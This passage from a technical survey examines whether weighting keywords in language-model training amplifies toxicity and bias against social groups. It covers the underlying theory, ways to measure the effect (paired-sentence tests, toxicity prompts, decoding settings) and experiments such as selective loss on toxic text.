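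This result depends on a word having the same weight everywhere. Under the TF-IDF rule of Li and colleagues, a word's weight varies with the passage, so the formula uses the word's average weight in each context. In the earlier example, a group's name had a weight of 5.37 in hostile passages that repeated it and 0.89 in ordinary passages that mentioned it once. If a passage's opening shows which kind it is, and the other words' weights average 1 in both kinds, the odds of the name rise more than fivefold after hostile openings and fall slightly after ordinary ones. The odds ratio between the two grows by a factor of six. TF-IDF can therefore strengthen the association between the name and hostile contexts, which a fixed table of weights can't do under the same assumptions.

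A developer could instead put extra weight on the ten words after each mention of *Muslim*, whatever those words are. Every candidate word at a given position then has the same weight, so the weight cancels out of the prediction. The extra weight only makes the model learn the patterns in the text sooner or more accurately. This still strengthens a stereotype if a model trained with equal weights would have learned it poorly.

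Repeating documents changes how often one word follows another in the training text. Suppose a group's name occurs 900 times in ordinary documents, where an insult follows it 2% of the time, and 100 times in a hostile collection, where an insult follows it 22% of the time. Overall, an insult follows 40 of the 1,000 mentions, or 4%. If the developer includes the hostile collection five times, an insult follows 128 of 1,400 mentions, or 9%. Helm and colleagues interpret token weighting as a form of data curation, but the two have different effects here, because a fixed weight on the name would have left the rate at 4%.

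### Limited capacity and shared parameters

The derivation assumes that a model can adjust its predictions in one context without changing them in any other. Real models have far too few parameters for that. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model can fit arbitrary predictions exactly in at most $k/(\omega - 1)$ contexts, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $\omega$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that is about 62,000 contexts, while the training text may contain trillions. Models can still predict usefully because language has patterns that let the same parameters serve many contexts.

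The last layer imposes another limit. It turns an internal vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that, in five families of models, the training signal lost 95% to 99% of its magnitude as it passed back through this layer, and part of what remained was noise spread over unrelated tokens. In the large Llama model examined most closely, however, the push towards the correct token kept its direction.

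These limits probably matter fairly little for a fixed keyword table. The model has to add the same amount, $\ln w(v)$, to the logit of a word $v$ in every context, and the last layer can do that with one of its internal dimensions. Weights that depend on the passage require different additions in different contexts, which takes more capacity. Either kind of weight can also change the scores of related words.

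Limited capacity can also make amplification worse than the formula predicts. A small model trained with equal weights might not learn to tell apart the two groups in the worked example. If the groups' names are equally common, it would give the hostile word a probability of 0.011 after either name, the average of 0.02 and 0.002. Extra weight on the hostile word increases the loss from errors on it, which could lead the model to learn the association already present in the text. The probabilities would then become 0.093 and 0.0099, and the odds ratio would rise from 1 to 10.2.

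Research on image classifiers gives another reason not to trust the exact size of the shift. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on a collection whose most common class had 200 times as many images as its rarest, and the model favoured common classes even more than their frequencies would justify. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues, 2022) argues that adding or subtracting logarithms of frequencies works properly only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. The value $\ln w(v)$ is best treated as a first estimate, especially by anyone who hopes to undo the shift after training.

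### Why weights can fade in classifiers

A more serious challenge comes from experiments in which weights made almost no lasting difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images labelled as dogs. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

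This happens because a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly. If the loss on each image approaches zero, multiplying some of the losses by 256 makes no difference, since there is no trade-off between images. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a mathematical account of this behaviour. Weights can still affect how quickly the network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. It learned to tell the rare digits apart by about step 70 with weights and around step 183 without them. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends with the same result either way.

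Text is different because one context can have many correct continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with *doctor*, *lawyer*, *reviewer* or *mother*. No model can give all four a probability of 1, so the loss can't fall to zero and the weights still matter. Thrampoulidis proves that, in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, training makes the differences between logits match the log odds in the data, provided the model can represent them. Replacing the word counts in that result with weighted counts adds $\ln w(v)$ to the logit of word $v$, as the formula predicts. A word that never follows a context in the data still gets no probability there, because its weighted count is also zero.

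However, long passages hardly ever recur word for word, so a model that reads the same text many times could learn each passage as a unique context with a single correct answer, much as the networks learned the images of cats and dogs. The effect of the weights could then fade. Worryingly, when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images, so that similar pictures had different labels, the effect still faded because the network could memorize the errors.

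Pretraining usually ends before the effect of the weights fades, mainly because the model reads most of its text only once or a few times. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually takes three or four. A pretraining run therefore looks more like the early phase of that experiment, when weights have a strong effect. Fading is more plausible when a developer repeats a small specialist collection dozens of times.

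A weight's effect also depends on regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that the same penalty helped in one setting but not when the classes were unequal in size. Removing examples from a class did change the predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, which suggests that the effects of changing the data last longer than those of changing the loss.

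### The case for weighting rare words

The calculations so far assume that a model with equal weights gives each word its true probability. If it gives rare words too little probability, some extra weight on those words could correct an error instead of creating one. This matters for bias because the names of small groups are often rare words.

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) found that the ordinary average loss can easily hide damage to rare words. They studied weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. (The "weight" here is a parameter, not a keyword weight.) They trained four models, with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, on film reviews. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the ordinary average loss from 0.051 to 0.068. When they averaged over the vocabulary instead, so that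 each distinct token counted equally however rare it was, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163.

The result is less alarming at a weight decay of 0.1, a common choice in large models, where the vocabulary average was 0.070, hardly more than without weight decay. Accuracy per token fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point even at a weight decay of 1.0. All these figures come from the training text, which the models had trained on many times, and a loss near 0.05 suggests they had nearly memorized it. Pinto and colleagues don't test keyword weights as a remedy.

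Developers differ in how they apply weight decay, too. According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 doesn't apply it to token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. This may spare rare words some of the harm. Developers also have a reason to keep strong weight decay elsewhere, because Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that it makes models easier to adapt later.

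Enlarging the vocabulary can similarly improve the average loss while making predictions of rare words worse. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared vocabularies of different sizes in models with 85 million and 450 million parameters. Larger vocabularies reduced the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and increased it on the 20,000 rarest. The average improved because frequent words account for most of it.

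The most precise evidence concerns the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the parameters. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studies Adam and similar optimizers, which divide each parameter's update by the size of its recent updates. When a rare token appears, it causes a large upward push, which the optimizer divides by a large number. Until the token appears again, the optimizer divides the small downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. The token's probability therefore settles below its frequency in the text.

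Kar derives the size of the error for a simplified optimizer and a token that appears at regular intervals:

$$\frac{\text{settled probability}}{\text{true frequency}} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1 - \beta_2}{f B}$$

Here $f$ is the token's frequency, $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, and $\beta_2$ sets how long past updates affect the optimizer. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token that makes up 12 in every million has $\kappa = 1$, and its predicted probability settles at 77% of its frequency. For a token ten times rarer, the predicted probability settles at about 3% of its frequency. In simulations where tokens appeared at irregular intervals, the shortfall for the rarest tokens was even larger.

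The size of the error depends heavily on batch size, however. Large pretraining runs use batches of millions of tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million, so the model would give most slurs and group names nearly the right probability. The error should matter more in small training runs, including much continued pretraining on specialist text.

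Putting a keyword weight into Kar's equations multiplies the settled probability by almost exactly that weight. A weight of 1.3 would therefore restore the token at 77%, and one at 3% would need a weight of about 29. Rules based on word counts often give much larger weights. *Power-Law Decay Loss for Large Language Model Finetuning* (2025) proposes a weight of $1/\text{frequency}^\alpha$. If *the* makes up 5% of a text and a group's name is one word in a million, the name gets 50,000 times the weight of *the* when $\alpha = 1$, and 224 times when $\alpha = 0.5$.

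A developer can check whether a weight corrects a model's underestimate of a word or overshoots by comparing the word's frequency in the text to the average probability it gets from a model trained with equal weights. If that probability is 23% too low, a weight of 1.3 corrects it, though this would count as amplification under the definition used here if the word were a slur. A weight of 5 would raise the word's probability to nearly four times its true frequency.

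## Measuring whether the weights amplified anything

To find out whether keyword weights amplified toxicity or bias, a developer has to train one model with the weights and another without them, then compare the two. The comparison is easy to get wrong because scores on the usual tests depend on things the weights are meant to change, such as how often a model mentions a social group.

### Matched models

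The models should differ only in the weights applied to their training text. They need the same starting parameters, the same text in the same order and the same number of training steps. The developer should also rescale the text weights by the same rule for every model.

Comparing the keyword-weighted model with an unweighted one isn't quite enough to show whether the choice of keywords mattered. Extra weight on any set of words leaves less training for the rest, which can make a model worse in general, and a worse model may write more or less toxic text regardless of the keywords. A third model, trained with the same weights on random words, shows how large this general effect is. The random words should be about as frequent as the keywords, split into about as many tokens, and include no slurs or identity terms. If toxicity rises by 3 points with the keywords and by 2.5 with the random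 words, the amplification is still 3 points, but the choice of words explains only half a point of it.

Under TF-IDF and similar rules, a word's weight varies with the passage. Researchers can train another model using each word's average weight in every passage. If this model is less biased than the TF-IDF model, the difference is probably because TF-IDF gives more weight to certain passages.

It also helps to test several weights. By the fixed-weight formula, weights of 2, 5 and 10 should raise a keyword's log odds by 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, so a bias score that climbs steadily across the three is more convincing than a single difference. This makes seven configurations: one equal-weight model, three keyword models and three random-word models.

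The developer should train each configuration with several seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the text. All seven configurations should use the same seeds, so that the developer can subtract one configuration's score from another's for each seed. Suppose five seeds give differences of 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.6 points between the keyword model and the equal-weight model. The average is 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so the weights may have had no effect. Five seeds for seven configurations make 35 training runs, which is realistic for small models or short continued pretraining but not for a large model trained from scratch.

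Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, applied the same logic to training text. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on posts from each of six online communities. Because the starting model and the procedure were the same each time, they attributed the differences in bias to the posts. But they trained only one model per community, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

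### How often the model produces the words

The first step is to measure whether the keywords have become more likely. Counting them in generated text is imprecise when they are rare. If a word makes up one token in 10,000, then 10,000 continuations of 20 tokens will contain it 20 times, give or take four or five.

The developer can measure this more precisely by running each model over unseen text and recording the probability it gives the keyword at every position, whether or not the keyword comes next. The developer can then average these probabilities separately for hostile and ordinary passages. Counts in generated text are still useful as a second check, because one generated slur can make the next more likely, and this effect doesn't appear when the model reads text written by people.

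For identity terms, the developer should record both the number of mentions and the share followed by an insult, because weighting a term can increase the number of mentions without changing that share.

### Differences between groups

The next measurement compares the probability of hostile words after different groups' names. In the earlier example, a weight of 5 widened the gap between two groups while leaving the odds ratio unchanged. The reason is that the gap also depends on how common the word is. If both groups' probabilities are close to some value $p$, then

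$$\text{gap} \approx p(1-p)\,\ln(\text{odds ratio})$$

because one unit of log odds changes a probability near $p$ by about $p(1-p)$. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the gap is 0.4 percentage points when the word has a probability of about 1%, and 1.9 points when it has a probability of about 5%.

The probability gap and the odds ratio can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model trained with equal weights gives a hostile word a probability of 2.0% after one name and 0.5% after another, while a model trained with keyword weights gives it 1.2% and 0.1%. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1 percentage points, but the odds ratio triples from 4.1 to 12.1. This could happen if extra weight on polite words made the hostile word rarer overall while the model also learned to distinguish the two groups more sharply. A developer could accurately report either that bias fell by about a quarter or that it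 tripled, so the report should include all four probabilities.

The odds ratio is also unreliable when it is computed from counts of rare words. At the 0.1% rate for the second name, the word would appear about once in 1,000 continuations. If it happened to appear twice, the ratio would be roughly halved, and if it never appeared, the ratio would be infinite. Computing the ratio from the model's own probabilities avoids this problem.

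### Paired sentences

Many developers measure bias with a ready-made set of sentence pairs. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers in the United States to write sentences about a disadvantaged group, then copy each one but replace the group with an advantaged one. One pair consists of the claim that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics and the same claim about people who live in mansions. Other workers checked the original 2,000 pairs, and the 1,508 that passed cover nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability.

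The test is for masked models. It hides one word at a time, but only words that the two sentences share, and adds up the log probabilities:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \ln P(u \mid \text{the other shared words and the group's name})$$

where $U$ is the set of shared words. The name itself always stays visible, so a sentence doesn't lose points because its group has a rare name. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence gets the higher score. The ideal is 50%. BERT scored 60.5%, and two later models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1% and 67.0%.

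This method largely misses the direct effects of a keyword weight. A weight on a group's name changes the probability of the name, which the test never scores. A weight on a hostile word makes the word more likely in both sentences, so the same sentence usually still scores higher. For example, if the word's probabilities in the two sentences are 0.02 and 0.002 with equal weights, a weight of 5 reduces the difference between their logarithms only from 2.30 to 2.23. The model produces the word almost five times as often, but the pair's result doesn't change. A clear change in the test score would therefore suggest that the association has changed, as long as the random-word models don't show the same change.

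Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to calculate these scores for next-token models. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the pairs as compatible with such models, whose log probabilities for the two sentences can be compared. But the log probability of a whole sentence includes that of the group's name, and a weight of 5 on a rare name raises it by about 1.6, which reverses the result in any pair where the other sentence was ahead by less than that.

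The disadvantaged group appears in the more stereotyping sentence in 1,290 pairs and in the less stereotyping sentence in the other 218, so weights on the names of disadvantaged groups would raise the overall score even if nothing else changed. The developer can detect this by scoring the two sets separately, because the score would rise on the 1,290 pairs and fall on the 218.

The pairs have well-known faults. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* points out that they concentrate on American biases and that short, isolated sentences miss bias that depends on context. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) found so much noise in this set and a similar one, StereoSet, that its researchers cleaned both before using them. One pair that Nangia and colleagues print as an example compares "People from the Middle East" with "People from the Canada", so a model might score the first sentence higher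 because of its grammar. Another of their printed examples compares mentally ill people with white people, which mixes disability with race.

The set is also small. At a score of 60%, the standard error is 1.3 points for all 1,508 pairs and more than 4 points for the 105 pairs about religion. Matched models are scored on the same pairs, so the developer can reduce the noise by comparing them pair by pair. Averaging the difference in log probability is also more informative than counting how often the stereotypical sentence is more probable, since a model's preference can shift a lot towards a stereotype without changing which sentence is more probable.

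Keyword weights that damage a model could also make it look less biased by lowering its score. BERT had the lowest score of the three models and was also the weakest at most language tasks.

### The toxicity of free text

The third measurement is how toxic the model's own writing is. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, the researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, serves as a prompt. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective gives each a toxicity score from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, the two main measures are

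$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the toxicity score of each prompt's worst continuation, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation. The small version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 after non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 after toxic prompts.

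Both measures depend on the number of continuations. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. A toxicity probability of 0.48 can occur even when far less than half the text is toxic. If every continuation had the same chance $r$ of being toxic, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be $1-(1-r)^{25}$, and 0.48 would correspond to an $r$ of 2.6%.

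By the same formula, the measure becomes less sensitive as it approaches 1. Doubling $r$ from 2.6% to 5.2% raises the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.74. Doubling $r$ from 8.1%, roughly GPT-2's rate after toxic prompts, to 16.2% raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.99. A developer who looks only at toxic prompts could miss a large effect, so the plain share of toxic continuations is worth reporting as well.

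The scores depend on the classifier's accuracy. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared Perspective with the researchers' own judgments on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. Agreement was 88% on the documents and 80% on the model's texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective is therefore less reliable on the kind of text this test produces.

Perspective is about to shut down, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026. A new experiment needs another classifier, such as the open-source Detoxify, and its scores won't be comparable with published Perspective scores. This matters little for comparing matched models, as long as the same version of the same classifier scores them all. The developer can check that the new set-up works by including a model trained further on toxic text, which should score clearly higher for toxicity.

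### Classifiers that react to a group's name

Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless sentences that name a minority. *RealToxicityPrompts* gives the example "I'm a gay man". Wald and Pfahler found a similar problem when they prompted their seven models (the original and six fine-tuned versions) with questions and statements about 15 groups. They collected 13,300 replies from each model and scored them with Detoxify and a sentiment classifier. Average toxicity was highest in replies about homosexual people. Wald and Pfahler suggest this could be because Detoxify rates the word *gay* itself as severely toxic, and replies tend to repeat words from the prompt.

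The sentiment scores had the same weakness. Replies from the original model averaged 0.427 for rich people and 0.007 for poor people, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the classifier scores the word *rich* as positive and *poor* as negative, so some of that gap would remain even if the replies described both groups the same way.

Comparing matched models removes this error only if they mention the group equally often, and a weight on an identity term changes how often a model mentions it. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts containing *gay* and 2% of other harmless texts. A model with equal weights uses the word in 1% of its texts, and a model with keyword weights uses it in 5%. Even if neither model writes anything hostile, the share of flagged texts rises from 2.2% to 2.9%, and the developer would wrongly report that toxicity increased by a third.

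One remedy is to replace the group's name with a neutral word such as *people* and score the text again. The score should mostly disappear if it was a false alarm, but remain mostly intact if the text is openly insulting. The replacement hides insults that only make sense with the name, so human raters should also read a sample of the original texts without knowing which model wrote them.

### Decoding settings

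Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, can change toxicity even when the model stays the same. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) tested the main decoding methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and CTRL (1.6 billion). The models were given 5,000 ordinary story prompts and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They wrote up to 200 tokens per prompt, and Perspective scored the results.

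With story prompts, the unlikely words caused much of the toxicity. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to $p$. Toxicity stayed level until $p$ reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL, then rose. A lower temperature, which makes likely words even more likely, reduced toxicity. Xu and colleagues also report that toxicity rises with $k$ in top-k sampling, which draws from the $k$ most likely words. Their averages for GPT-2 hardly support this at small values of $k$, since they were 0.216, 0.206 and 0.209 for $k$ = 10, 20 and 40.

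With toxic prompts, the pattern reversed because toxic words were among the most likely. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall, made the output considerably more toxic, especially when it kept more candidates.

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models amplify toxicity, because samples of GPT-2's training text had an average toxicity score of only 0.133. This comparison is weak evidence because the model was writing fiction, which may well contain more violence and swearing than ordinary web pages. Stories people wrote from the same prompts would have been a fairer baseline.

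Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found the opposite relation between model and data. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on 20,000 sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection built to include a lot of toxic text. In each round they added 5,000 sentences, 4,000 of which had endings generated by the model, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on the larger set. They ran 13 rounds with three seeds and scored the output with Detoxify.

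With nucleus sampling, 14.5% of the model's endings were toxic both at the start and at the end. With beam search, the share fell about 3 points to 11.5%. The original training text was 23% toxic, so the model was less toxic than its data under both methods. Since a model can be more or less toxic than its data, a model trained with equal weights is a much safer baseline than the data.

Beam search did amplify the use of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing. The average number per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 under nucleus sampling. Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on such growth. If one round of training never shifts a bias by more than $\delta$, and each round adds $m$ texts by people and $k$ by the model, the total shift is at most $\delta(m+k)/m$, or $5\delta$ in this experiment. So if keyword weights shift a bias by up to 2 points each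 round, and four-fifths of the new text comes from the model, the total shift could reach 10 points. The increase in quotation marks under beam search exceeded the estimated limit, probably because beam search doesn't reproduce the proportions in the data.

Decoding can also change the apparent strength of a keyword weight. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$, including the $\ln w$ that the weight added, so the effective weight becomes $w^{1/T}$. At a temperature of 0.7, a weight of 5 acts like a weight of about 10. Nucleus sampling can have a more abrupt effect. A slur with a probability of 0.004 may fall outside the nucleus and never be sampled. A weight of 5 raises its probability to about 0.02, which may be enough to bring it inside.

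The main comparison should use plain sampling, with a temperature of 1 and no words excluded, because its output follows the model's probabilities directly. The developer should then repeat the test with the settings that users will get.

### Average perplexity

Perplexity on unseen text is the usual check that a change in training hasn't harmed a model, but it says almost nothing about a few rare words. If a word has probability $p$ and the model learns exactly what a weight of $w$ implies, the average loss rises by

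$$\ln\bigl(1+(w-1)p\bigr) - p\ln w$$

For a word with a probability of one in 10,000 and a weight of 5, the average cross-entropy loss would increase by 0.00024 nats. A perplexity of 20 would become 20.005, although the model would produce the word five times as often.

Even a large change in perplexity is a poor guide to bias. Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted a model by training it five times as long, which raised its perplexity from 32 to 599. Under beam search, this model ended with 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7, so it was less repetitive despite its much higher perplexity. Perplexity is still worth recording as a sign of general damage, alongside the loss on the keywords and on the matched random words.

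### Reading the results

The table lists the most likely patterns. Each compares the keyword models with the equal-weight model.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The keywords are no more likely than before | The weights had no lasting effect, or the code has a bug. The other scores can't show whether working weights would amplify bias. |
| A hostile word's log odds rise by about $\ln w$ for every group; the gap grows and the odds ratio stays level | The model uses the word more about everyone. The weights amplified toxicity and the gap, but not the association with one group. |
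| The odds ratio rises with the weight, and does not rise in the random-word models | The model associates the word more strongly with one group. This is the clearest sign of amplified bias. |
| The model mentions a group more often and toxicity scores rise, but the share of hostile mentions stays level | There are more hostile mentions in total, the classifier is reacting to the name, or both. Replacing the name and scoring again helps to separate the two. |
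| Scores change about as much in the random-word models | The change comes from weighting in general, not from the choice of keywords. |
| Probabilities change but the generated text does not | The decoding settings are hiding the effect. A higher weight or a different setting could expose it. |
| Scores rise at one weight and fall at the next, with wide confidence intervals | The differences may be chance. The test needs more seeds. |
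| The keywords are more likely, while toxicity and both group measures stay level with narrow confidence intervals | The weights caused no measurable amplification for the words, groups and weights in the test. |

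## What experiments have shown

No published experiment appears to test keyword weights or masking rates directly for toxicity or social bias. Li, Larson and Leach were not testing for either, but they trained two copies of each model on the same text, one with TF-IDF weights and one with equal weights, and a test of amplification needs such pairs. Anyone with the trained models could score them for toxicity, but a null result would mean little, because each model in the memorization experiment was trained on only about 5 million tokens, and most kept their original parameters frozen.

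Zhou and colleagues compared 39 masked language models, and their results suggest that training objectives and tokenization are important factors in bias that earlier research often neglected. There is thus reason to expect that changing the objective could change a model's bias. But the models also differ in size, data and language, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weighting keywords.

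The other evidence is indirect. Experiments that changed the loss on selected words are much closer to keyword weighting than those that changed the training text, because changing the text also alters what the model reads.

### Removing the loss from toxic sentences

The closest experiment changed the loss on toxic text but kept that text in the model's input. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) calls this method SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). The researchers started from a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters whose developers had filtered its training text for toxicity. They replaced about 5% of the text in the last 4 billion tokens of its training data with Reddit documents that had failed the filter, then reran that part of the training.

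The replacement text came to 212 million tokens. A classifier scored each sentence, and only 34 million tokens were in sentences it rated definitely toxic. Another 81 million were in possibly toxic sentences, and the remaining 97 million were in harmless ones. Wang and colleagues compared five treatments of this text:

| Model | Harmless Reddit sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
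| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless text only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
| Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Zero loss | Ordinary loss | Zero loss | Zero loss |
| Reversed loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Reversed loss |

Zero loss is the same as a weight of 0. The model reads the toxic sentence and can use it to predict later text, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the sentence itself. The reversed loss actively penalizes the model for expecting a toxic token. If the model gives that token probability $p$, the loss is

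$$-\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0.02 when $p$ is 0.02 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9. Wang and colleagues limited this penalty to definitely toxic sentences because applying it to the doubtful ones slightly harmed the model.

The researchers measured toxicity by having each model continue 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with greedy decoding and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They measured recognition of toxicity by training a linear classifier on each model's internal vectors to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. They trained each of the four new models three times, varying the text order and the selection from Reddit.

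The model trained with ordinary loss generated significantly more toxic text than the others. The original model generated the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxicity, and training it on harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve this. Both SLUNG models recognized toxic comments better than the model trained with ordinary loss, while generating much less toxic text. A weight below 1 therefore produced a negative $A$ under the definition of amplification used here.

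The experiment had no control model with zero loss on an equal number of randomly chosen sentences. This probably matters little, because the zero-loss model skipped only about 3% of its training tokens. Its perplexity on text like OLMo's usual training data was 10.82, compared with 10.83 for the model with ordinary loss, so general damage probably does not explain the difference in toxicity.

The classifier is a bigger source of doubt. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the word *gay* appeared in 4.1% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, but in only 0.7% of all continuations. For a model trained on text with the toxic parts filtered out, the word appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. As real toxicity falls, false alarms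 can make up a larger share of the high scores, so the scores could understate how much SLUNG reduced toxicity.

The reversed loss also worsened predictions of harmless text. Perplexity on unseen, non-toxic Reddit documents was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for zero loss and 17.41 for ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that reversing the loss pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. The result is evidence that changing the loss on some tokens can affect predictions of other text, as expected when all predictions share parameters.

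In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, out of 1 billion. More toxic text improved recognition under both ordinary and zero loss. It also made the output more toxic, though much less so under zero loss. The reversed loss gave a good trade-off with small amounts of toxic text but worked less well with large ones. They ran only one seed for each setting, so the general trend is more reliable than any single comparison.

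Toxicity rose even though the toxic sentences had zero loss. The classifier must have missed some of them, and the harmless sentences in a hostile discussion may still have a hostile tone. If so, giving slurs a weight of 0 is unlikely to eliminate toxicity, because the sentences around them still have ordinary weight.

The two SLUNG models still had the best combinations of high recognition and low toxicity after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests with good answers. Wang and colleagues used 150,000 examples, and recognition improved in every model. The effects of a different loss during pretraining can therefore survive at least a short round of later training.

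### A keyword weight of zero on names

A second experiment in the same paper is even closer to a keyword table because it attaches the weight to particular words. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short descriptions of invented authors, such as Jaime Vasquez, a true crime writer. They set the loss on the authors' names to zero or reversed it, and left the loss on everything else unchanged. They then asked the models questions about the authors and used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

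| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Zero loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Reversed loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. When names had zero weight in the loss, the model mostly began its answers with *he*, *she* or a description instead. The fixed-weight formula predicts this. If some answers in the training text begin with a name and others with a different word, a weight of 0 on names gives all the probability to the other words. The share of answers beginning with a name didn't fall quite to zero, presumably because three passes through the text were too few for the model to stop copying names entirely.

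The experiment also tests the claim that weighting a group's name mainly changes how often the model writes the name, and has much less effect on what the model associates with it. The zero-loss model named authors about an eighth as often as the ordinary-loss model, but gave about three-quarters as many fully correct answers. So the claim roughly holds here, although the drop in correct answers suggests an indirect effect too.

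This small experiment used fine-tuning and descriptions of invented people, and the researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments against their own on only 15 answers. The result is still the best available evidence that weighting a word changes how often a model produces it. It isn't evidence about insults or stereotypes, which the researchers deliberately left out of the descriptions.

### From lower weights to higher ones

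Both SLUNG experiments used weights of 0 or 1, or reversed the loss, whereas a developer who favours keywords raises their weights above 1. According to the formula, this should make those words more probable. In the earlier example of a hostile word with a probability of 0.02, a weight of 5 should raise the probability by 0.073. That is more than three times the predicted decrease of 0.02 from a weight of 0, which Wang and colleagues tested.

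Toxicity scores might not follow this curve closely. In the toxicity experiment, Wang and colleagues gave zero weight to whole sentences, including words like *the*. A keyword table would instead raise the weight of a slur everywhere, even in a news report that quotes it, and leave the rest of a hostile sentence at 1. The TF-IDF rule resembles SLUNG in reverse if hostile passages repeat certain words more than ordinary passages do. Greedy decoding would also hide any increase below the threshold described earlier.

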